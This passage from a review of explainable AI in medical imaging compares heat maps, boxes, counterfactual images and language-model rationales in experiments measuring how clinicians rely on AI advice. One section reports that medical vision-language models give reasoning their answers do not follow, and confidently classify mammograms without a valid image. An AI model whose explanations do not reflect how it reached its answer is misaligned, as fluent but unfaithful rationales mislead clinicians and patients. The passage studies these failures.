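| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference in the first row is clear. The difference in the second could be chance, though with only two cases per physician where the AI was wrong, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. The AI gave six right answers for every two wrong ones, so the overall averages are about 75.5% for boxes and 70.5% for typical examples. If the averages in each row held at other error rates, boxes would stay ahead unless the AI was wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

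The physicians who saw boxes also spent less time considering the advice, and they followed it more readily whether it was right or wrong. The researchers describe this as reliance without verification. Boxes may therefore have helped partly because physicians checked less, which is an advantage only while the software is usually right. The physicians did not seem to notice the effect, since they found the two kinds of explanation about equally useful.

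Three radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation by hand to imitate a very good system, so the experiment can't show how well computer-generated boxes or comparison cases would work. It also had no group that saw the advice without an explanation.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, by Gaube and others, reports an experiment comparing correct AI advice with and without annotations. The 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians read X-rays more accurately when the advice came with annotations. The 106 radiologists did not improve significantly, but they were already getting most cases right. The analysis covered only six X-rays, and the participants knew their answers would not affect real patients.

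Showing doctors several similar cases may work better than showing them a single typical example. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies in which clinicians assessed explanations, describes an experiment in which 16 doctors saw similar past cases instead of a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and the specialists gained most. One possible reason for the difference is that a single example illustrates the AI's answer, whereas several cases lead doctors to weigh up the alternatives themselves, but this is a guess because no experiment has compared the two.

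### Adding heat maps to a prediction

There is only weak evidence that computed heat maps add anything to a prediction. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas on 25 brain MRI scans, first without AI, then with its prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heat map. The heat map came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and heat map.

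The AI's prediction significantly improved the neurosurgeons' grading, but adding the heat map did not significantly improve it further. The heat map's gain of 0.8 percentage points was about seven more correct grades over 875 readings. The neurosurgeons changed some answers after seeing the heat maps, but 31% of those changes were wrong. Neurosurgeons can usually find a tumour without help. They have more difficulty judging how aggressive it is, and a coloured area over the tumour doesn't show which feature suggests a higher grade.

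The review's other examples are similar. Sixteen orthopaedists diagnosed no more accurately when the software added coloured saliency maps to its predictions. In a breast cancer experiment, 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations: a confidence score, a map of the tumour, and an enhanced map that included the confidence. They found the more detailed versions harder to understand and diagnosed less accurately with them than with the simplest AI output.

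In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype network with nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar, who estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages.

| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate, heat maps and matching training images | 14.3 days |
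| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The model's estimate cut the clinicians' error by about a third. The further fall of 1.4 days could easily have been due to chance, as there were only ten participants. The clinicians would have done better by copying the model's estimate every time, so their main problem was that they relied on it too little. Their reluctance to follow the model is more surprising because they normally work out a fetus's age from measurements and had no training in judging it by eye.

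Nicolson and colleagues also measured how far each clinician moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

A sonographer who first estimates 190 days, sees the model's estimate of 205 and settles on 200 has moved 10 of the 15 days towards the model, a weight of advice of about 0.67. The average was 0.65 with the model's estimate alone and 0.71 with explanations, but the difference was not significant. Explanations made participants slightly more confident in their answers but did not increase their trust in the model, which if anything fell.

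Participants varied widely around the averages. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and two agreed with the model every time in both stages. Some clinicians estimated less accurately with explanations than without them, and the participants who said the explanations had helped were generally the ones who had improved. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would improve. A hospital that bought the software would therefore struggle to tell which staff should see the explanations.

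### When the software is wrong

Wrong advice can have a very large effect on clinicians' decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

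| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right.

Researchers have also tested how radiologists perform when AI misses a cancer. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test set of 60 mammograms, in which the AI had missed something on 14 and raised a false alarm on another 14. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists found 71% of the cancers without AI but 39% when the AI had missed them. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. A heat map of suspicious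 findings would be of little use in these cases, because the AI has not detected anything to highlight.

Supporters of explanation hope that when the software is wrong, the region it marks will make clinicians more cautious. Ud Din and colleagues discuss an experiment that tested this with 92 radiologists, who made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Some saw only the AI's suggestion, some also saw a heat map, and some saw the suggestion with both a heat map and numerical details of the findings. Neither kind of explanation reduced the radiologists' over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, so a faulty heat-map method can't explain the result, though better designs might have worked better.

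In a 2023 JAMA experiment, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps could expose a model that relies on a shortcut. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure, and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The clinicians also saw model predictions, some from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians saw a heat map with each prediction.

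Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11 points. Heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points, and that could have been chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. These clinicians faced the same choice between pneumonia and heart failure as the doctor treating the woman in the emergency department, and the heat maps did not reliably warn them that the software was favouring one answer for a bad reason.

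The best evidence on the other side is an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, which AuntMinnieEurope describes in *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with its recommendations, then with the recommendations and Grad-CAM heat maps, in sessions at least a month apart. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category.

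When the AI's altered recommendation appeared before the radiologists had decided, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heat maps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When it appeared after a first reading, they wrongly revised a correct answer in 33.9% of cases without heat maps and 17.2% with them. The least experienced radiologists benefited most from the heat maps.

These effects are much larger than any others found for heat maps, and there are reasons for caution. The study had only six readers, and they saw the heat maps in the last of three sessions with the same mammograms, when they may have remembered some images or grown more sceptical of the AI. More importantly, the researchers altered the recommendation but not the model. If the heat maps still came from the model's original computation, they may have fitted the original recommendation better than the altered one,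 and radiologists could have noticed the mismatch. A model that was really mistaken would produce a heat map consistent with its mistake, much as Jabbour and colleagues' biased models did.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a version of the patient's own image, edited so that the model gives a different answer. For the woman whose X-ray scored 0.90 for pneumonia, it would be a similar X-ray that the network scores low. The radiologist compares the two to see which changes lowered the score.

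Developers commonly make such images with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of networks trained against each other. In outline:

1. A generator network takes an X-ray that the diagnostic network has labelled "pneumonia" and produces an altered version.
2. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the generator's pictures from real X-rays of healthy people. The generator learns to fool it, so its pictures become realistic.
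3. The diagnostic network scores each altered picture. Training penalises the generator if the answer is still "pneumonia".
4. Training also penalises unnecessary changes, for example by requiring another generator to turn the altered picture back into the original.

If the white patch fades in the woman's counterfactual image and everything else stays the same, the patch probably influenced the model's prediction. If the patch remains and the image loses the grain typical of a portable machine, the radiologist has found a shortcut. Unlike a heat map, a counterfactual image could reveal a shortcut that isn't confined to one part of the image, such as overall sharpness.

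However, the generator learns what healthy X-rays look like in general, so it might remove the wire from her heart monitor because healthy people rarely have one, even if the wire hadn't affected the diagnostic network's output. Nicolson and colleagues chose prototypes over counterfactuals partly because generative models offer little guarantee that the edited images will be plausible and clinically meaningful.

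In the largest test of counterfactual images that Ud Din and colleagues found, 118 participants were randomly assigned to see counterfactual images, LIME, or layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score back through the network to the pixels. Those who saw counterfactuals understood the AI better, trusted it more and were more satisfied with the explanations.

But those participants had no medical expertise, so the result doesn't show that counterfactuals would improve a radiologist's diagnosis. More trust is an improvement only if people can still recognise wrong answers. The radiologists in Ketabi and colleagues' survey were also fairly unenthusiastic about counterfactuals. An experiment like the one in Milan, with counterfactual images and a model that makes its own mistakes, would be far more informative.

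### Explanations in live use

Most of these experiments took place on a screen, outside live patient care. Ud Din and colleagues describe one study in which a hospital deployed AI with Grad-CAM heat maps in its emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 45 physicians received its results on chest X-rays. The model was accurate, but according to the review the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

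This could mean that the physicians ignored the software, or that they had usually already reached the same conclusion. An emergency doctor also knows the patient's symptoms, oxygen level and test results, so an X-ray score may add little. Laboratory experiments tend to leave out that information, so they probably exaggerate the effect of both the prediction and the explanation.

By contrast, in a study at three centres, an explainable system that analysed ultrasound video in real time helped clinicians grade narrowing of the carotid artery in the neck more accurately. The video was the main evidence for the grade, so the AI could contribute more than it did in the emergency department.

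### Why the results differ

A theory from research on human decisions explains some of the pattern. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) summarises the argument that people choose whether to over-rely on AI by weighing the effort of checking an explanation against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. If the effort outweighs the risk, they follow the AI without checking. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy.

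A doctor can easily check a mark on a suspected bleed by looking for blood at the marked place. A heat map over a glioma leaves the neurosurgeon with the same hard judgement she had before. The most important difference between the studies may be that some displays point to a finding a clinician can verify by eye, while others try to explain a model's computation, which she can't see. In Gaube's two experiments and at Johns Hopkins, the displays that helped most clearly when the advice was correct all pointed to a finding.

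The theory explains the failures with wrong advice less well, since the radiologists who saw hand-made heat maps on mammograms could also have checked the marked places. Perhaps dense breast tissue looks suspicious once the software has marked it. A BI-RADS category is a matter of judgement, so the image may not clearly show that a suggestion is wrong, whereas a mark on an ordinary piece of skull is visibly wrong.

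Whether explanations help depends on both the reader's expertise and the difficulty of the case. Radiologists who already read nearly all the X-rays correctly have little room to improve, while novices have much more, but experts also benefit when the case is hard enough. At Johns Hopkins, radiologists did better with boxes than with typical examples only when the AI reported low confidence, while other physicians did so only when it reported high confidence. The non-specialists were probably willing to act on a box only when the AI's confidence was high, whereas the radiologists could judge the marked area themselves and found the box most useful when the advice seemed unreliable.

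The AI's errors also varied between studies. Where the error rate is known, it ranged from a fifth of cases in Gaube's study to nearly half in the eye-tracking study of radiologists. The kind of error may matter as much as the rate, because a display that protects clinicians from one kind may do nothing about another. Pesapane's team shifted a category by one step, Jabbour and colleagues built in a consistent bias, and the software in the eye-tracking study missed cancers.

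When clinicians see the explanation may also matter. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that, in experiments with skin images, people relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. The radiologists in Pesapane's study were misled at nearly the same rate whether the recommendation came before or after their own reading, although the researchers measured the two situations differently. Having radiologists commit to their own reading first would be easy to try, but Pesapane's result suggests it would not be enough to protect them from a plausible AI mistake.

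## Do written explanations from language models help or mislead?

A written explanation can state what a heat map leaves the radiologist to work out, which is what the marked region means. For the woman in the emergency department, a language model might write that there is consolidation in the right lower lung, consistent with pneumonia. Radiologists write this way themselves, and they can compare the sentence with the X-ray in a few seconds. The sentence may also explain why the network returned 0.90, depending on how the software produced it.

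### How a model writes a rationale

A vision-language model handles images and text together. It describes an X-ray roughly as follows:

1. An image network converts each patch of the X-ray into a list of numbers.
2. A language network receives these lists along with the user's question, in much the same form as it receives words.
3. The language network calculates how probable each possible next word is, adds a likely one to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text until the answer is complete.

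Each new word therefore depends on the image and on everything already written. The model learned these probabilities from large amounts of text, often including radiologists' reports. Reports that diagnose pneumonia often mention consolidation, so "consolidation" is a likely word after "pneumonia because of", whatever led to the diagnosis. Radiologists don't give the use of a portable X-ray machine as a reason for diagnosing pneumonia, so if the network had relied on traces of the machine, text in the style of a report would almost certainly leave this out. A heat map might have highlighted the edge of the film.

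A model's written reasons can affect its diagnosis only if it writes them before the diagnosis. In this format, called chain of thought, the reasons become part of the input for the diagnosis. But the model still has the image, so it can reach the diagnosis without using the reasons.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, built a chest X-ray system that makes a diagnosis before explaining it. Its image network produces a 7 by 7 grid with 1,024 numbers in each cell and uses the grid to predict findings. A language network then receives the grid and a predicted finding, and writes a sentence explaining the finding. The researchers trained the language network on explanations from real radiology reports, so if the image network wrongly predicts pneumonia, the language network will probably still write a good sentence about pneumonia.

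In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used their own classifier to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, then asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles images and text, only to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's calculations, so it could only describe features that would support the diagnosis. The classifier mistook one harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but nobody knows whether the classifier responded to it.

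Developers can limit what a language model can make up. In *MIRROR* (2026), a design for chest X-ray reports, the language model receives the classifier's findings and their locations but never the image, so it cannot report a finding that the classifier did not detect. But if the classifier is wrong, the report will repeat the mistake in fluent prose. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which a language model puts the results of a separate explanation method into words, so the text can be no more faithful than that method.

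### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, warn that models' written reasoning is often unfaithful. Researchers can test this by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes with it. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, ran this test on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, using 1,000 questions for each model from a public set about X-rays and other scans. Their main results are based on the roughly 500 questions with a fixed set of answers, usually yes or no.

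1. The model receives an image and a question, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. Another language model changes exactly one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as left to right or present to absent, and records the answer that the edited reasoning implies.
3. The researchers insert the edited reasoning as though the first model had just written it, and let that model complete the answer.
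4. Among the cases where the edit should change the answer, they count how often the model gives the implied one.

Suppose the model reasons that there is fluid around the right lung and answers "yes" to a question about fluid. If the reasoning is then edited to say that there is no fluid and the model still answers "yes", it did not get its answer from the text.

| How the edited reasoning reached the model | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
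|---|---|---|
| As its own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| As evidence from outside | 33.3% | 55.9% |

The table shows how often the answer matched the edited reasoning. Rewording the text without changing any clinical detail altered only 1.7% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 2.8% of MedGemma's, so most of the changed answers were caused by the edits to clinical content. The stated reasoning therefore affected the answer in most cases. But in about a quarter of LLaVA-Med's cases and well over a third of MedGemma's, the answer did not follow the edited reasoning, and a radiologist could not identify these cases by reading the explanations.

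The gap between the two rows also shows how much the result depends on the test. If Bhowal and Mahanta had presented the edited text only as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med would have appeared largely unaffected by it. Within that test, the model adopted the implied answer less often when the text was labelled as its own earlier finding (16.0% of cases) than when the same text had a neutral label (34.3%).

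Both models were least likely to follow edits that swapped left and right. When Bhowal and Mahanta replaced the scan with a plain grey image, both relied more on the text. So a model can use its reasoning consistently even when that reasoning has little to do with the patient.

### Does the reasoning depend on the image?

Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, tested that connection by asking four small, openly available models to classify mammograms, state their confidence in each option and give a one-sentence reason. In some rounds they replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank picture, or left it out. The right answer in those rounds was "none of the above", which they had added to the options.

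One of the four models, a version of MedGemma, never declined when asked for a BI-RADS category without a valid mammogram, and it assigned categories with an average confidence of about 95 out of 100. Another model, Lingshu, declined only about a fifth of the time. The other two declined about nine times in ten, but one of them also rejected 63% of the real mammograms, so it was mostly declining regardless of the input.

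The explanations usually agreed with the answers, but for BI-RADS categories the most common result was that both were wrong. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that either is right. A correct answer can also come with a wrong explanation, which a test of accuracy alone would miss. In one example, a model correctly chose BI-RADS 0, which means that the radiologist needs more information before deciding, but explained that the breast looked normal.

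These models did poorly at the task. None of them beat always choosing the most common BI-RADS category, so the results are weak evidence of how a good commercial product would perform. The tests also can't show how a model arrived at an answer, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge.

Larger models have related problems. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) tested three leading models on clinical photographs and found that they missed or invented important findings, particularly when the photograph came with a second kind of image. In one example, a model described a patient's pupils as roughly symmetric when given only the photograph, but described the right pupil as smaller when also given an X-ray. The photograph was the same, so the X-ray apparently changed what the model reported in it. A doctor reading the second explanation would take the small pupil as independent support for the diagnosis.

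Better training data may help. Sharma and colleagues recorded 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries thinking aloud about chest X-rays while using a cursor to trace the areas they were discussing. The resulting 103,592 accounts of 50,312 X-rays were more accurate than the reasoning of current models, and models trained on them wrote text that was more faithful to the image. Such training also makes a model sound more like a radiologist, so developers would have to check that its accuracy improves at least as much as its persuasiveness.

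Hospitals may not be able to rely on a second model to catch bad explanations. In *Med-StepBench* (2026), models judging whether statements matched an image accepted more false statements when a plausible rationale came with them. Rationales written by clinicians generally misled the models more than those written by language models, perhaps because clinicians' rationales more closely resembled the medical text in the models' training data.

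### Moles, rashes and 623 laypeople

Unfaithful written explanations could still help people reach the right diagnosis, and Xu and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In one, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or GPT-4V's written explanation.

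| Change in laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. People followed the AI more often but did not get better at judging it. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and laypeople given correct advice did better with poorly rated written explanations than with poorly rated heat maps. Wrong advice with a written explanation also made laypeople's confidence a less reliable guide to their accuracy.

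The text rarely described signs that were not there. More often it applied a real criterion, such as an irregular border, to a mole that met it only partly or not clearly. A dermatologist could dispute that, but a layperson has no experience of how irregular a harmless mole can be.

On these figures, compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation raises accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 6.5 when the AI is wrong, so explanations help on average if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. With an AI that was right 83% of the time, laypeople improved by 7.7 points with written explanations and 4.8 with predictions alone. A company could truthfully advertise this as an improvement, but a percentage of correct answers gives a missed melanoma the same weight as needless worry about a mole. A person with a melanoma who accepts a well-written reassurance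 may not see a doctor for months.

### What happened with doctors

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs covering a range of skin diseases. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. With AI, that rose by 21.5 percentage points on average.

Written explanations gave the physicians the smallest improvement, 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology news article by Zewe, reported that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. They did on average, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.268), and its 95% confidence interval ran from 20.7 points worse with written explanations to 4.4 points better.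 Only about 38 physicians saw each kind of display, so the experiment can't show that they performed worse with written explanations than with the prediction alone.

These detailed results come from the 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's university department. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a trade press report on the final version, gives the same figures for laypeople (13.4, 21.1 and 14.6 points) and physicians (17.7 and 25.8), and reports that the physicians' difference was not significant.

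Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by about 2 points at most, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, since a physician can check an explanation against what she already knows. But the physicians started at 11.5%, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong answer with the AI's wrong answer was misled, but her score stayed the same. The laypeople started at 69.7%, so the same behaviour would have clearly lowered their scores.

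Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. This is better evidence that expertise protects people, because both groups did the same task. Still, the researchers counted participants as deferential if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. On a task this hard, many people would meet that definition without following the AI.

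Written explanations had one clear benefit for physicians. Their confidence matched their accuracy much better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.494 against 0.084), which matters because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a dermatologist.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half of the participants in each experiment gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's advice from the start, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by 0.5 points for laypeople and 2.0 for physicians, and neither difference was significant.

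Participants seemed to defer more when they saw the AI first. The share of deferential laypeople rose by an average of 8.4 points, though this was not significant, and the share of deferential physicians rose by 19.0 points among those who saw written explanations. But the 153 physicians were divided among four displays and two orders, with about 19 in each group, so 19 points represents about four people. According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. That could be true even though overall accuracy was equal, if following the AI helped enough when it was right.

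Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. But Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis and made little difference afterwards. A late suggestion may be less likely to mislead because doctors are less likely to use it.

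### Step-by-step answers for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, gave the most favourable result for written explanations. In it, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience diagnosed the same 20 published cases, each with a short written history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single answer, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or as one diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

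| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Wrong advice they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 75% | 5.0 | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the text accompanying the wrong diagnosis was accurate. Step-by-step explanations were also 7.2 points better than single answers, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 14.2.

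GPT-4 was right in 16 of 20 cases when it explained its reasoning step by step and in 15 when it gave a single answer, so radiologists in the step-by-step group received better advice as well as a different format. The extra correct case is worth up to 5 points, which could account for much of the 7.2-point difference. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step format still did better (p = 0.016). But when they kept only the cases in which the formats were all right or all wrong, it had no significant advantage. Accuracy was then 94.0% with steps, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single answer. As they point out, this excludes the cases where AI support mattered most, but the groups also received different diagnoses in those cases, so it is hard to credit the explanation for a difference that the diagnosis could have caused.

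Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with steps as with a single answer. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation contained mistakes (94.0%) than when it did not (90.8%). They seem to have judged the diagnosis more than the reasoning.

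"Step by step" may also be a misleading name. The example Spitzer and colleagues show begins with the diagnosis, a cancer that had spread from the eye, and then lists supporting findings. The single answers usually included some justification too, averaging about 63 words compared with 189 for the step-by-step answers, so the experiment compared short explanations with long ones more than it compared explanations with none.

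The list of five diagnoses did surprisingly badly, given that doctors routinely consider alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looked complete, which discouraged radiologists from considering other diagnoses. The text also argued against each of the lower-ranked diagnoses, which gave radiologists reasons to dismiss one that might have been correct.

### Text, heat maps and both together

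Kayser and colleagues tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with written text, and 20 with both. The AI's suggestion was right in 70% of cases.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays overall. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone and 63.8% on average with the other displays.

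Three radiologists had also rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. When the AI was wrong but the text was mostly accurate, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than with no explanation. An accurate description of a cloudy area in the lung can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, because several diseases look like that. Checking that every sentence is true would not protect the woman in the emergency department if each sentence fitted both heart failure and pneumonia.

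The combination of text and map worked best when good explanations came with right suggestions and poor explanations with wrong ones. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. One reason may be that the text names a finding and the map shows where to look for it, so the doctor can more easily notice when the finding isn't there.

Participants liked text far better than heat maps and rated it highest on every quality they were asked about. They also thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same AI. Wagner and Schlippe's participants had similar preferences. A hospital that asked its staff which display they preferred would probably choose text, but text alone did worst when the AI was wrong.

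### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies tested different readers. When the AI was wrong, text explanations misled laypeople and Kayser and colleagues' participants more than heat maps did. Spitzer and colleagues' experienced radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step explanations as with single answers, although the list of five misled them much more often. Xu and colleagues' comparison of physicians with students also suggests that expertise matters, though its measure was weak. No experiment gave laypeople, general physicians and specialists the same cases, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the apparent effect of expertise.

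The effect of advice also depends on how accurate people are without it. Someone who chooses between two answers and is already right 70% of the time can lose a lot by following bad advice. A physician who must diagnose a skin disease from an open-ended list, and is right 11.5% of the time, has much to gain from the name of a disease she had not thought of. If the name is enough to remind her of the disease, a rationale adds little.

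The readers also differed in what they could verify. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists had a written history, so they could check whether the patient had been blind in one eye for years and whether the scan showed masses in the liver. Kayser and colleagues' participants had to compare the text with faint shadows, and Xu and colleagues' laypeople had to judge whether a mole was asymmetric enough to be dangerous. Explanations seem safest when they consist of facts that readers can look up or see for themselves. The same feature distinguished the more useful image-based displays.

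The three studies used GPT-4 and GPT-4V, which are several generations old, and a modest system that Kayser and colleagues trained to study imperfect AI. Newer models should be right more often, which favours written explanations. If the laypeople's gains and losses stayed the same and the AI was right 95% of the time, written explanations would add about 4 points over the prediction alone, up from about 3. But each mistake may do more harm, because a better model's errors are likely to be on harder cases and supported by more fluent text.

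## Does design with clinicians lead to better-placed trust?

In Kayser and colleagues' study, participants rated written explanations highest, but text alone misled them most when the AI was wrong. This is a problem for human-centred design, which relies on users to find out what works. Its advocates, however, expect explanations designed and tested with clinicians to satisfy them and also help them trust the software when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

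### More trust and well-placed trust

Trust is well placed when a clinician's reliance rises and falls with the AI's correctness, which Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) call appropriate reliance.

Suppose two radiologists each read the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia with the help of software that is right on 80 of them and wrong on 20.

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the software when it is right | 78 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
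| Follows the software when it is wrong | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct diagnoses | 80 | 88 |

Radiologist A follows the software 96 times and would probably report more trust in it than Radiologist B. She does no better than the software alone, because she follows it almost as often when it is wrong (90%) as when it is right (97.5%). Radiologist B rejects eight correct answers but catches 16 of the 20 errors. The difference between how often radiologists follow correct answers and how often they follow wrong ones shows how well placed their trust is. It is 7.5 percentage points for A and 70 for B.

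Doctors who routinely dismiss good software would do better if they trusted it more. Gaube and colleagues found that doctors reading head scans lost more accuracy by rejecting the software's right answers than by accepting its wrong ones. But an explanation that raises trust equally in every case won't help doctors tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Why questionnaires can mislead

Researchers often ask clinicians to rate their trust in the whole system with a single score. A score of 4 out of 5 doesn't show which results a clinician would reject.

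Even asking clinicians whether they could rely on a system may measure only their opinion of it. *CHORAL* (2026) describes a system that interprets health data recorded by patients and shows clinicians where its AI components disagreed. Clinicians rated it 4.68 on average as a clinical reference they could rely on, compared with 4.34 for a simpler version. The difference was not significant (p = 0.064), and even a larger difference wouldn't have shown whether clinicians would reject a wrong assessment.

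A review by Ud Din and colleagues describes a test in which Wysocki and others studied how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six types of AI output. The ophthalmologists understood some types better than others, and they often overestimated their understanding. A doctor who wrongly believes she has understood a heat map has no obvious reason to check her interpretation.

The review also cites an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians looked at explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Ratings can also understate how much clinicians rely on AI. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway.

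### Fifty-one studies with clinicians

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. They started with 9,305 records and kept 51 studies. Of the papers they read in full, they rejected 90 because no health professional had evaluated the explanations, the most common reason for rejection at that stage.

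The 51 studies had 861 clinicians in total. This figure appears to include the 118 people who tested counterfactual images, whom the review describes as non-experts. Without them, the total is 743. The median study had 10 clinicians, and 33 studies had 10 or fewer.

The table shows results from studies that measured an outcome directly, for example with a rating scale or a diagnostic test. "Safety" means whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

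| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference between explanations | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

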